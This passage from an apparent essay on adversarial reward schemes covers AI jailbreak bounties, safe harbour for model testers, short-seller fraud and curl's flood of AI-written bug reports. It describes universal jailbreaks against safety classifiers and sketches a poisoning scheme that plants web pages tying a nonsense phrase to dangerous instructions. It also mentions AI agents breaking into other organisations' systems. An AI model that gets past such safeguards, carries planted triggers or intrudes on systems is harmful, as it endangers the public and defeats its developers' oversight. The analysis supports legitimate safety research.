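The developers' best-known recent bounties pay for universal jailbreaks, a narrower and more dangerous subject. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that gets a model to answer a range of forbidden questions, usually about biological or chemical weapons. Rewarding universal jailbreaks makes judging easier, because the developer can write the questions in advance and check whether the model has answered them. It also saves the developer from paying for many small variations that each work on a single question.

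Anthropic used a bounty to test Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen what users ask its Claude models and what the models answer. It gave invited participants ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the version they tested was a prototype that refused too many harmless questions and was expensive to run.

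In February 2025 Anthropic opened an improved version to the public for a week, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four entrants got through all eight questions, each finishing in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case.

The filters in the first test may not have been much stronger than the ones that broke in the public test, even though hunters found no universal jailbreak in the first. If hunters find one every 3,700 hours on average, they have about a 44% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different filters and questions. The public test was also easier than a real attack, because participants learned at once whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic didn't update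 the filters during the week, which it could do in normal use.

Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total, or about $15 per hour of work by all the participants. It promised no money until the third day, and then only $30,000, so most people who started probably weren't doing it for the money.

The rewards have since grown. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. The programme has no closing date, and Anthropic gives participants free access to a copy of its latest model with the filters on.

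OpenAI started with a limited round for GPT-5 in 2025. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten biological and chemical questions, and $10,000 for the first team to get all ten answered using several different prompts. Because only the first finder is paid, teams have to race each other. If five equally good teams each spend time worth $10,000 pursuing the $25,000 prize, and one of them is sure to succeed, each has an expected payment of $5,000 and would do better to stay out.

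In April 2026 OpenAI opened another round with five questions, limited to GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of its coding tool Codex (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). On 9 July it made the bounty permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Its announcement, *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), doesn't mention whether anyone had won the earlier rounds. The higher reward might mean that nobody had succeeded, or that OpenAI had received useful reports and wanted more.

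### Google pays for damage

Google launched a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025, after paying bug hunters more than $430,000 for AI faults under an older programme. The new bounty pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data through a flagship product such as the Gemini app, and up to $15,000 for one that extracts sensitive data (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*). Bonuses can raise the payment for a single report to $30,000 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*).

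Google doesn't pay for jailbreaks, prompt injections or alignment problems in themselves. It doesn't think a bounty suits such problems, so it wants people to report objectionable content through a button in the product. A hunter could therefore earn $20,000 for tricking an assistant into altering a stranger's files, but would earn nothing for getting it to produce racist abuse in a private chat.

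The reasoning goes back to Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which distinguish a security hole from an "abuse risk". A hole needs a fix, but an abuse risk often comes with a useful feature that Google wants to keep. For example, a chatbot that can write a persuasive letter for a charity can also write one for a swindler. Google can make large-scale misuse harder, but it can't remove the risk without removing the feature.

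Defining a fault by the damage it does makes reports much easier to judge and price, but it leaves out harms that build up slowly. If a chatbot gives slightly worse medical advice to people who write in poor English, no single conversation may look like an attack, and the person reporting it has no stolen file to show the panel.

### Who may look, and who decides

Both permanent biology bounties are open only to people the developer has accepted, and participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Participants in Anthropic's programme may reveal that it exists and that they take part. They need Anthropic's permission to publish a jailbreak, even one it has since blocked, or to describe the questions, the filters or the models they tested.

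Some secrecy is reasonable, because a method of getting weapons advice is dangerous if the wrong people read it, and it may still work on other companies' models after one company has blocked it. But in ordinary software the secrecy usually ends after an agreed period, often 90 days. A developer could also keep the method secret and still publish how many reports it received, how many it confirmed and how long the fixes took. Anthropic published much of this after its 2025 public test, including the number of hours and the mistakes its automatic grader made.

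Secrecy also makes bounty hunting less rewarding. If finding a universal jailbreak still took 3,700 hours in total, a $50,000 reward would come to less than $14 an hour. Public credit could make up for some of the low pay, as it did for the readers who framed Donald Knuth's cheques, but hunters get little credit for discoveries they can't describe.

In these programmes, the developer both pays the bounty and decides whether it has been earned. Anthropic decides by its "sole criteria and discretion" whether a jailbreak reveals enough harmful information, and OpenAI decides what a partial success is worth. For example, a technique might get full answers to four of OpenAI's five questions and a vague answer to the fifth. If OpenAI counts the vague answer, it owes $50,000. Otherwise, it can pay any amount it chooses.

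A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars has little reason to cheat a hunter out of $50,000, and hunters who felt cheated might take their next discovery elsewhere. Anthropic paid almost twice what it had promised in 2025. Developers are probably more tempted to reject a valid claim to avoid embarrassment than to save money, since confirming a jailbreak means admitting that the safeguards failed. Keeping the results secret may make the developer a fairer judge, because it can confirm a fault without telling the public. But then customers and regulators learn nothing from the bounty unless the developer chooses to tell them.

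### Safe harbour for people who test without an invitation

Researchers who reject these terms can test a public model on their own, but they risk losing their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether it reproduced other people's work. He spent hundreds of dollars replacing lost subscriptions. Researchers who lose an account may also lose access they need for other projects.

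Most of the major developers' terms of service banned jailbreaking and similar tests, even for research. Some developers promised not to sue people who looked for security holes in good faith, but Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide alone what good faith meant. Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two commitments:

- A legal safe harbour, under which the developer would not sue anyone who tested a model in good faith and followed its published disclosure rules.
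- A technical safe harbour, under which the developer would not suspend such a person's account, or would restore it after a transparent appeal.

The first commitment lowers L, the expected legal cost, in the inequality p × R > c + L. The second lowers c because researchers wouldn't have to keep buying new accounts, but neither commitment pays anyone to search.

A criminal can also claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection would depend on what people did, which courts could examine afterwards, and that anyone who broke the disclosure rules would lose it. They suggest that universities or nonprofits vet researchers for account access on the developer's behalf. A developer could still undermine this by choosing only friendly institutions. No company can promise that prosecutors won't bring criminal charges.

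OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. According to Piao and colleagues, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI faults had some form of safe harbour by 2025, compared with 18% of the others. Some of these safe harbours probably protect only people looking for ordinary security holes.

A safe harbour might not protect someone who tests a model for profit. The definition of good faith that Longpre and colleagues adapt from the US Department of Justice covers research whose results serve "primarily to promote security or safety". A short seller looking for evidence against Anthropic would struggle to meet it. American copyright law can also make it a crime to deliberately circumvent technical protections for private financial gain. A safe harbour meant to support adversarial rewards would have to judge testers by how carefully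 they tested and disclosed, regardless of what they hoped to earn.

### Sharing reports between developers

The same flaw can affect several companies' models at once. In ordinary software, public catalogues and coordination centres help spread news of security holes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes a similar system for flaws in AI models, including flaws that aren't security holes. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests centres that would forward each report to everyone subscribed to its subject, so Meta, for instance, would receive every report about its Llama 3.3 model.

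There is little sign that developers share reports with competitors now. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Many of the researchers the team spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Someone who finds a flaw in five companies' models has to work out where to report it and fill in five different forms.

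FLARE-AI is a free tool for reporting flaws in AI, with six compulsory questions. The finder fills it in once and chooses which developers, agencies and databases should get the report. The tool warns people not to send sexual images of children, because possessing them can be illegal even as evidence. It doesn't keep the reports, partly because a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

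FLARE-AI makes reporting easier but offers no reward, and its makers have yet to measure whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. It may also conflict with paid bounties. A bounty hunter in Anthropic's programme who found a jailbreak that also worked on Google's models couldn't send it to Google without Anthropic's consent. Developers could solve this by allowing confidential reports to other affected companies. They could also split the reward, so that the first company to hear of a flaw in five models didn't have to pay $35,000 alone.

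### Failures that fall outside the bounties

Piao and colleagues also compared the companies' rules with 320 incidents recorded through 2024. About 26% involved discrimination or toxic content and another 15% misinformation, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems. The rules suited technical attacks much better, but model theft and attacks using deliberately misleading inputs made up less than 10% of the incidents.

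The mismatch is probably smaller than it looks. The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news reports and submissions from the public. Journalists can easily write about an offensive chatbot answer, but a company can quietly fix a security hole that a bounty hunter reports. The database therefore undercounts bounty hunters' successes, just as the studies of corporate fraud undercount the frauds that auditors stop.

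For the same reason, such a list can't show who finds most AI failures. In the two cases above where the first finder is known, an ordinary user found the fault in Twitter's cropping and an artist found Midjourney's copying. Neither was working for a bounty, and both faults were visible to anyone who used the product. These cases show that people find some faults without a reward, but not how many faults stay hidden because nobody has a reason to look.

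Neither biology bounty would have paid anyone for discovering that AI agents were breaking into other organisations' systems, as they did in the summer of 2026. The hunters tested how a model answered a fixed list of questions. To catch an agent during a break-in, someone would have needed access to the developer's or the victim's internal records, which the bounties didn't offer.

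## How do people cheat when they are paid to find fault?

Most adversarial rewards are open to strangers, and some of them cheat. A short seller can profit from a misleading report that frightens investors. A bounty hunter can send in a hundred worthless reports and hope that one gets through, and a relator can sue an innocent company and wait for it to settle. Each payment depends on something that usually accompanies a real fault, such as a falling share price or a settlement, and the cheat tries to produce it where there is no fault. Anthropic and OpenAI admit only approved hunters to their biology bounties, which keeps out people who want the money without finding a real fault.

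### Attacks under false names

In *Short and Distort* (2020), the law professor Joshua Mitts studied 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on medium-sized and large companies, published between 2010 and 2017 on Seeking Alpha, a website where investors post their views on shares. The targets' share prices fell and then sharply recovered, and Mitts put the total mispricing at more than $20.1 billion. That is about $12 million per attack, or 0.4% of the value of a $3 billion company.

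Anyone who knows that a post is coming can make far more than 0.4% with put options, whose value can rise many times faster than the share price falls. An early version of the study found "extraordinary" options trading before 86% of the posts, according to Reuters' *Short & distort*. Mitts also compared options trading around the pseudonymous attacks with trading around similar attacks that authors had published under their real names. He couldn't identify the traders, but he argues that very few people could have known about a post in advance.

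He argues that this keeps working because a pseudonym is easy to replace. Suppose an author earns $30,000 from an honest attack and could earn $100,000 from a false one. If the author expects to write ten more honest attacks, losing readers' trust would mean losing $300,000, so lying doesn't pay. But an author who can start again under a new name that readers trust immediately would keep that future income. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Short and Distort* (2018), a summary of the research, reports that the manipulation happened when an author had few past reversals or no history.

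Carson Block, founder of Muddy Waters, disputes nearly all of this. His *Distorting the Shorts* (2022) argues that Mitts's own data show that investors largely considered the pseudonymous articles correct, and that the authors' trading didn't cause the price falls. Block makes his living from short selling, so he has an interest in the answer. Mitts had contacts on the other side. The Japan Times (2022) reports that in August 2018 he approached Farmland Partners, a property company whose shares had dropped after an anonymous post. Mitts told the newspaper that he wanted to be objective and wasn't opposed to short selling.

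The options trading shows that somebody expected the post to move the price, but it is weaker evidence of lying than it looks, because honest activist short sellers also take their positions before they publish. The price recovery is better evidence, but investors can overreact to an accurate post too. In an online appendix, Mitts considers whether provocative writing alone could explain the reversals, and replies that the earlier purchase of put options is hard to attribute to coincidence. But an author who buys options and then writes provocatively about a real problem would produce the same pattern.

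In the studies of activist campaigns described earlier, by contrast, the targets of better-known short sellers were on average still far behind the market a year later. Most of those short sellers publish repeatedly under the same name and would lose future readers if they published a false report. Mitts's results probably apply mainly to authors who have no such reputation to protect.

### The conviction of Andrew Left

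Andrew Left did have a reputation to lose. As Citron Research, he had accused the drug company Valeant of accounting irregularities and was eventually proved right. On 1 June 2026 a jury in Los Angeles convicted him of taking part in a securities fraud scheme and of 12 further counts of securities fraud, and acquitted him of four others. The government's case depended on what he told readers about his own trading. It didn't depend on his research being false, according to Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026), and regulators later pursued some of his targets for fraud.

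In one of the clearest examples, Left profited from a recommendation to buy. In November 2018 he bought call options on the chip maker Nvidia, which gave him the right to buy its shares at a fixed price within three days. He then tweeted that Citron was buying Nvidia and that the price, then about $143.64, would reach $165 before $120. Less than two hours later he had sold everything he bought before the tweet, with the shares at $150 to $151. He made at least $960,000, according to the Justice Department's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*. His target implied a rise of 15%, and he sold after about 5%. Earlier that day he had written to a portfolio manager, "Do you want to make some fast money", and asked for an argument that the shares were too cheap.

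He did much the same with shares he criticised. In January 2019 he shorted the streaming company Roku, called it "uninvestible" on Twitter, and then claimed to be watching from the sidelines. Prosecutors said he made $700,000 that day, according to Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers* (2026). Before publishing, he often entered orders to close his positions at prices far from his targets. The government put his total profit from such trades between 2018 and 2023 at more than $21 million.

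Prosecutors also said that Left gave hedge funds advance notice of his reports in return for part of their trading profits, and arranged false invoices to hide the payments, according to The Irish Times' *Short seller Andrew Left found guilty of securities fraud* (2026). He was charged with hiding these arrangements while presenting himself as independent, not with selling his research to funds.

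Left testified that he believed everything he published and that no law made him hold a position for a set time after publishing. His lawyers argued that fraud means taking people's money or property, whereas his readers had lost only information about his trades. They also argued that forcing him to reveal his trading plans would violate his right to free speech.

The prosecution replied that Left had told half-truths, meaning statements that mislead by leaving something out. His disclaimer said he might trade at any time, but prosecutors said that if he already knew he would trade, he should have said so. The jury asked for more information about the disclaimer during the trial, and the judge's instructions allowed jurors to consider whether Left should have disclosed his plan to close his positions. Block told Institutional Investor that this instruction was valid grounds for an appeal.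 He thinks it stretches a Supreme Court decision about companies that sell shares to the public, whereas Citron sold no shares and owed its Twitter followers no special duty.

The prosecution's argument is persuasive in the case of the Nvidia trade. Readers who knew that Left would sell within two hours would surely have paid less attention to his $165 target. But the same rule could apply to a short seller whose report is entirely accurate and who covers quickly only to limit the risk.

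Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, told Bloomberg that the verdict would scare short sellers "into silence". But careful short sellers can probably protect themselves with little effort by adding disclaimers. Muddy Waters now warns that it may buy back the shares it has shorted at once. Kerrisdale Capital told readers to assume that it had shorted "lots and lots" of the shares just before publishing and would buy lots and lots back straight afterwards. These warnings deal with the half-truth, but they don't make the research more accurate, and a short seller who is truthful about the trade could still exaggerate the fraud.

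Companies will also use the verdict. Fenwick advises targets to save deleted posts and check whether short sellers quickly bought back shares after a report, as evidence for prosecutors or a lawsuit. *DOJ Secures Securities Fraud Verdict Against Short Seller* (Anders, Flodr and Holt, 2026) describes the verdict as an additional tool for targeted companies. Companies with something to hide can use it too. Wirecard's critics spent years under investigation for their trading while the company's invented cash went unexamined.

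The conviction isn't secure yet. Left's lawyers asked for a mistrial because the jury used an old verdict form and found him guilty of an 18th charge, lying to a federal agent, which was never part of the trial (Bloomberg Law, *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over ‘Unusual’ Courtroom Error*, 2026). The judge had dismissed that charge a month earlier because it belonged in a Florida court (Law360, *USA v. Left*).

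Left's lawyers have also asked for a new trial, arguing that jurors should have known about an investigation into trading in the shares of Grand Canyon Education, whose chief financial officer testified for the prosecution. The company disclosed in August that the authorities were investigating trades by someone outside the company. Nobody has publicly accused the chief financial officer of wrongdoing. Left's lawyers say he was the only witness to tie Left to false statements rather than omissions. The court scheduled arguments on the motion for 1 December and moved sentencing from 31 August to 8 December, according to Law Street Media's *When Wall Street’s Watchdogs Become the Suspects*. Left can appeal only after he is sentenced, and faces up to 25 years in prison on the main count.

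### How curl's bounty failed

People can farm bounties with very little skill and no trading account. The curl project, which makes a free program for transferring data over the internet, began paying for reports of security holes in April 2019. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 real flaws, or about $1,100 each. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, considered the bounty program a success.

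In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) wrote that curl was receiving about two security reports a week. About a fifth were AI slop, meaning plausible nonsense from a chatbot, and only about 5% of the year's reports had identified genuine vulnerabilities. Most of the worthless reports therefore weren't obviously AI-written, although he suspected that a chatbot had produced many of them. He gave no exact figure for earlier years but said that the valid share had dropped significantly.

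When 5% of reports are valid, the volunteers have to read 19 bad reports for every good one. If each bad report takes three hours to disprove, they spend 57 hours on bad reports for each real flaw. That time could easily cost more than the bounty, even before anyone starts on the repair.

The inequality p × R > c + L explains why people keep sending such reports. Looking properly for a flaw in curl may take days, so c is high and the work is worthwhile only if the chance of success is good. If someone can get a chatbot to write a report with $5 worth of their time, a 1% chance of a $1,000 reward is enough. AI has also reduced the work of searching for real flaws, but it has cut the work of pretending to search to almost nothing.

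Stenberg tried several remedies, according to the Linux news site LWN. He made people declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat better, but it didn't stop the reports.

In January 2026 curl received seven reports within 16 hours, and had received 20 since the start of the year, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*. That was more than twice the rate of the previous summer. Stenberg ended the bounty that month. In a post quoted in LWN's *Stenberg*, he wrote that the endless slop took "a serious mental toll" and complained of reporters who twisted whatever they found into a critical vulnerability. By the end, the programme had paid over $100,000 for about 87 confirmed flaws, according to The Stack.

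A ban on AI would also have excluded good reports. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that Stenberg knows of more than a hundred AI-assisted reports that led to corrections. LWN reports that he blames people who submit whatever a chatbot produces. Ending the bounty gives those people less reason to submit reports, and anyone who cares about curl can still report a flaw without pay. But it also removes a professional bounty hunter's reason to spend a week on the code.

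Other programmes have kept their bounties by narrowing them. Google pays only for AI faults that do specified kinds of damage, and the biology bounties vet people before they start. Neither approach would suit curl very well, because its old bounty already paid only for security holes and a handful of volunteers would have to do the vetting.

### Faults planted for the reward

A person could plant a fault and then have someone else report it for a reward. This would leave the product worse than before, while a worthless report only wastes time. Anyone can offer code to an open-source project such as curl, so a contributor could hide a subtle security hole in a useful improvement, wait until the project accepts it, and have a friend report the hole. The resolver would be right to confirm the report because the hole would be real.

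Humanity's Last Exam paid both the people who wrote its questions and the people who found errors in them. A question writer who knew that a bounty was coming could have submitted a wrong answer, taken a share of the prize pool, and had a friend report the error for the bounty. A similar trick might work on an AI model. Someone could publish web pages that link a nonsense phrase to dangerous instructions, hope that a developer trains a model on them, and claim a bounty for discovering what the phrase does. This would be slow and unreliable, but very hard to trace.

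Barring people from claiming rewards for their own mistakes is sensible, but they can easily get round the rule with an accomplice. A stronger rule would pay only for faults that had been in the product for a year. If other people have a 5% chance of finding a planted fault each month, then almost half the time one of them will find it before the planter can claim the reward. But this rule would pay nothing for finding new faults quickly, which is what benefits users most.

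### Serial relators and nuisance suits

A qui tam suit costs far more to file than a bug report, but a relator who has worked out how to spot one kind of false billing can test other companies for it at little expense. Serial relators file many similar suits, often based on public records rather than inside knowledge.

Suppose developing the test costs $100,000, and each suit then costs $10,000 to file. A relator who sues 30 hospitals spends $400,000. If three hospitals cheated and settle for $2 million each, and the relator's share is 25%, the relator receives $1.5 million and the government $4.5 million. Both gain, but if the other 27 hospitals are innocent and each spends $150,000 on lawyers before its case ends, they lose $4.05 million between them. The relator has no reason to consider that cost, and the government doesn't pay it.

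Relators abuse the system when they sue without caring whether the company is guilty. They can profit from this because even innocent companies sometimes pay to end a case. If defending a baseless suit would cost a hospital $800,000, it saves money by settling for $300,000. Suing repeatedly can still be legitimate. Sholto David, who found manipulated images in published cancer research, had no inside knowledge, and his method would work just as well on other institutes.

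The False Claims Act makes this less profitable than in an ordinary lawsuit. When the government stays out of a case, it still gets at least 70% of the settlement, so the relator would receive $75,000 to $90,000 of the $300,000. The relator also needs written consent from the court and the attorney general to drop a suit. A lawyer may still find such cases worthwhile, since the company usually pays the relator's legal costs as well.

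Shareholder suits against companies give a rough idea of how many weak cases a large reward can attract. In Dyck, Morse and Zingales's study of corporate fraud, 285 of 501 suits failed the tests for a serious case. One test was that no judge had dismissed the suit.

Dismissals are an imperfect measure of abuse. The government can ask a court to dismiss a qui tam suit that would take more staff time than it is worth, even if the accusation is true, while a baseless suit that ends in a settlement counts as a success. A better measure would be how often relators who file many suits win money for accusations that hold up under close examination, but a settlement usually ends the case before anyone examines the evidence closely.

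### Making cheating more expensive

Requiring short sellers to disclose their positions imposes little burden, and many already disclose more fully since the Left verdict. Disclosure helps readers discount what they read. But if it includes the size of the position, a company's supporters can use it to hurt an honest critic by buying shares to force the price up. Disclosing only that a position exists and when the short seller plans to close it avoids most of this danger.

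A minimum holding period would do more against reports that move the price for only a few hours. Nvidia's shares fell back to $144 the day after Left's tweet. Someone who bought at $143.64 and had to hold until then would have gained 36 cents a share, compared with about $7 for someone who sold when Left did. In Mitts's sample too, if the price recovered soon after an attack, an attacker who had to hold until then would lose most of the profit.

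But a holding period also hurts short sellers who are right too early. General Electric's shares, for example, recovered before the SEC acted, and a short seller who wasn't allowed to cover would have lost more as the price rose. The rule would need an exception for anyone whose broker demands more collateral, and a cheat could borrow heavily to qualify. A period of a day or two would probably catch the crudest schemes while adding a tolerable risk for everyone else.

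Requiring a track record makes it harder to cheat under a disposable pseudonym. A bounty could pay only people with three confirmed reports elsewhere, and a website could hold back attacks by authors with no record. These rules would have stopped many of the people who pestered curl. They would also have excluded Zatarra, which had never published anything before it accused Wirecard of fraud. Newcomers need some way to earn a reputation, perhaps by having an established researcher vouch for them.

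Cost-shifting, which makes the loser pay the winner's lawyers, works best in lawsuits. If an innocent company spends $800,000 on its defence, a relator (a private person suing on the government's behalf) who expects to lose nine times out of ten faces an expected bill of $720,000. But an honest employee with a 70% chance of winning still faces a 30% chance of owing $800,000, which few employees could pay. The False Claims Act therefore lets a court make the relator pay the company's costs only if the government stayed out, the company won, and the suit was clearly frivolous, clearly vexatious or mainly meant to harass.

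### How a refundable deposit works

For bounties, a deposit is simpler to enforce. Everyone who submits a report pays a small sum, which the programme returns if the report is valid. Unlike a ban, a deposit still works when a cheat opens a new account, because the new account has to pay too.

Let D be the deposit and p the chance that the programme accepts the report. Ignoring legal costs, submitting it is worthwhile if

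p × R − (1 − p) × D > c

Suppose the reward is $1,000 and the deposit is $50.

| Reporter | Chance of acceptance | Cost of the report | Expected profit without a deposit | Expected profit with a deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone pasting in a chatbot's output | 1% | $5 | +$5 | −$44.50 |
| An experienced researcher | 60% | $200 | +$400 | +$380 |
| A user with an unproven suspicion | 5% | $20 | +$30 | −$17.50 |

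The deposit ruins the first person's business and barely affects the researcher. But it also deters the honest user in the last row, who has noticed something odd and can't tell whether it is dangerous. That user's report may be worth checking. If the suspected flaw would do $100,000 of damage, a 5% chance of catching it is worth $5,000, far more than the cost of checking.

The table also applies only to people who can spare $50. A student in a poor country may earn less than that in a week, and would have to risk it on the judgement of strangers. Even the researcher has a 40% chance of losing the money. Someone who expects the programme to deny an embarrassing fault has a lower p, however good the evidence, and a programme that keeps forfeited deposits has another reason to deny the fault. Giving the forfeited money to a charity would remove that incentive.

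Under a gentler rule, people would lose the deposit only if their report was careless or invented, not if they made an honest mistake. If the user in the last row then had a 10% chance of losing the deposit, the expected profit would be $25, and reporting would be worthwhile again. Someone pasting in a chatbot's output, with a 90% chance of losing it, would still expect to lose $40. But somebody would have to decide which mistakes were honest, and curl's volunteers were already spending too much time on bad reports. The volunteers could instead accept reports without a deposit from anyone willing to give up the reward. The user could then report the suspicion for free, and people who only wanted the money would have no reason to report anything that way.

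## When does paying two opposing sides reveal more than paying one neutral investigator?

Adversarial rewards pay people to attack a claim. An American trial has paid advocates on both sides, and a judge or jury that does no investigating decides between them. Under the inquisitorial procedure common in continental Europe, the judge investigates. Economists have worked out when two partisans reveal more of the truth than one neutral investigator, and the answer depends a good deal on who already has the evidence.

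### Evidence that people can hide but not forge

Suppose a used machine is equally likely to be worth $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 or $50,000. The seller has an inspector's certificate of the true value and can hide it but not alter it. If no seller showed a certificate, a buyer would pay the average, $30,000. Sellers whose machines are worth $40,000 or $50,000 would therefore show theirs.

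A buyer who sees no certificate now knows that the machine is worth at most $30,000, and will pay $20,000, the average value of the remaining machines. So the seller of a $30,000 machine shows the certificate too. That lowers the price without one to $15,000, so the seller of a $20,000 machine shows the certificate as well. Only the seller of the worst machine has no reason to show it, so the buyer can infer that a machine without a certificate is the worst. Economists call this unravelling.

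A buyer can sometimes learn the truth without paying an investigator or hearing from the seller's opponent. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that competition between the parties may be unnecessary if the person deciding is sophisticated enough and knows what the parties want and what evidence bears on the decision.

A seller's silence is harder to interpret if half of all sellers never had their machine inspected. A buyer would then pay about $25,700 for a machine without a certificate, and sellers of the two cheapest kinds could withhold their certificates and pass as sellers who never had one.

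A rival dealer with copies of the certificates would solve this problem. The rival wants to lower the price, so it shows every certificate below $25,700, and the seller shows the rest. This works even if the buyer is naive and would pay $30,000 for any machine without a certificate. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition doesn't generally make up for a naive or badly informed judge, but can help if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

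Paying two opposing sides reveals more only if the rival has the documents to prove its case. Short sellers suspected Wirecard for years but couldn't get the bank statements that would have proved them right.

Investors also don't seem to treat silence as an admission of guilt, since shares in companies that ignored an activist short seller's report didn't fall on average in the first few days. A company with nothing to hide may stay silent to avoid drawing attention to the report.

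### Paying for a search

Often nobody has the evidence yet, so the decision-maker has to pay someone to look for it. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued that paying two partisans can cost less than paying one investigator. The example below follows their model as presented in *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003).

A hospital can use a new scanner more, stop using it, or change nothing. One search looks for evidence that the scanner helps patients, and another looks for evidence that it harms them. Each search costs K and finds its evidence with chance x. If only one search succeeds, the hospital follows that evidence. If both succeed, the findings cancel out and the hospital changes nothing, as it would if both had failed.

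The hospital can't write a contract that pays for good evidence, because a court couldn't tell afterwards whether the evidence was good. But everyone can see what the hospital decides, so it pays according to the decision. The hospital can't sensibly pay for a decision to leave things as they are, because an investigator could earn that money by doing nothing.

Suppose one investigator receives a prize w whenever the hospital changes course in either direction. Exactly one of the two searches succeeds with chance 2x(1 − x), while a single search succeeds with chance x. The investigator will make both searches only if that is at least as profitable as making one:

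2x(1 − x)w − 2K ≥ xw − K

Rearranging gives the smallest prize that is enough:

w = K / (x(1 − 2x))

Now suppose the hospital hires two advocates. One receives a prize only if the hospital uses the scanner more, and the other only if it stops using it. Each wins by finding evidence when the opponent doesn't, which happens with chance x(1 − x). If the opponent is searching, an advocate will search as long as x(1 − x)w is at least K, so the smallest prize is:

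w = K / (x(1 − x))

The table compares the two arrangements for K = $10,000 and x = 30%.

| | One investigator | Two advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | $83,333 | $47,619 each |
| Chance of winning it | 42% | 21% each |
| Total expected pay | $35,000 | $20,000 |
| Total cost of the searches | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The investigator is more expensive because a successful second search can cancel the prize won by the first, whereas an advocate's search can only help that advocate. The prize the investigator needs grows without limit as x approaches 50%, and no prize is large enough once x reaches 50%.

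This calculation favors the lone investigator by assuming they commit to both searches before seeing any result. An investigator who had already found evidence that the scanner helps patients would stop, since the other search would cost another $10,000 and could only lose them the prize.

Beniers and colleagues also assume that the searchers care only about their average profit and can't forge or conceal evidence. In their model, the hospital can't fine the searchers or check how hard they worked, and whether evidence exists on one side is independent of whether it exists on the other.

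The most important rule is that pay depends only on the decision. If the hospital could pay $33,333 for each piece of evidence, a single investigator would also make both searches for an expected $20,000, and the advocates would lose their advantage. *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts that depend on the information provided, and still finds partisans cheaper than impartial agents. Presumably someone who already wants an outcome needs less money to look for evidence that supports it.

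The theory also leaves out conscience and other motives besides money. The lone investigator in the model skips the second search whenever that pays better, but many real investigators would do it for a salary because they take pride in their work or fear for their reputation. The *Financial Times* reporters who investigated Wirecard had no prize to lose if they found evidence in the company's favour.

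Two advocates can also become expensive if each has time for a second search after the first fails, a case Beniers and colleagues studied. Once one advocate has found evidence, the other can no longer win and can only restore the status quo. The hospital therefore has to pay for the status quo too, which means it sometimes pays advocates who have found nothing.

Suppose that each side has a 50% chance of having evidence to find, and that a search finds existing evidence 60% of the time, so x is still 30%. After one failed search, the chance that another succeeds is only about 17%. By their formulas, each advocate would expect to receive about $58,000 for $17,000 of searching. The hospital can reduce the excess by letting one advocate finish before the other starts and basing the second advocate's prize on what the first one found, but the decision then takes longer.

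Another option is to hire one adviser who disagrees with the person deciding. Che and Kartik (2009) found in *Opinions as Incentives* that such an adviser works harder to gather information but reveals less of it. Similarly, activist short sellers will pay private investigators to check a company's factories, but have little reason to publish the results if the investigators find nothing wrong.

### Which side should have had the proof?

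*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who hears two opposing parties with one who investigates alone and is, on average, as well informed as the parties. Hearing the parties gives better results, because the arbitrator can put the burden of proof on one of them.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a company's claim is as likely to be true as false. The company has a 90% chance of holding proof of the answer, its critic has a 30% chance, and each shows its proof only if it helps its own side. If the claim is true, only the company would show proof, so there is a 10% chance that both stay silent. If the claim is false, only the critic would show proof, so that chance is 70%. When both are silent, the claim is therefore false in seven cases out of eight, and the judge should rule against the company.

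A judge who follows this rule is right 95% of the time. An investigator with a 60% chance of finding the proof, the average of the company's and the critic's chances, would be right only 80% of the time, because half of the guesses after a failed search would be wrong. The judge does better because he knows which side was more likely to find proof if it was right. If the company and the critic each had a 60% chance, the judge in this example would do no better than the investigator.

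AI developers know far more about their models than outsiders do, so if neither a developer nor its critics can settle a safety claim, a judge should treat the claim as unproven.

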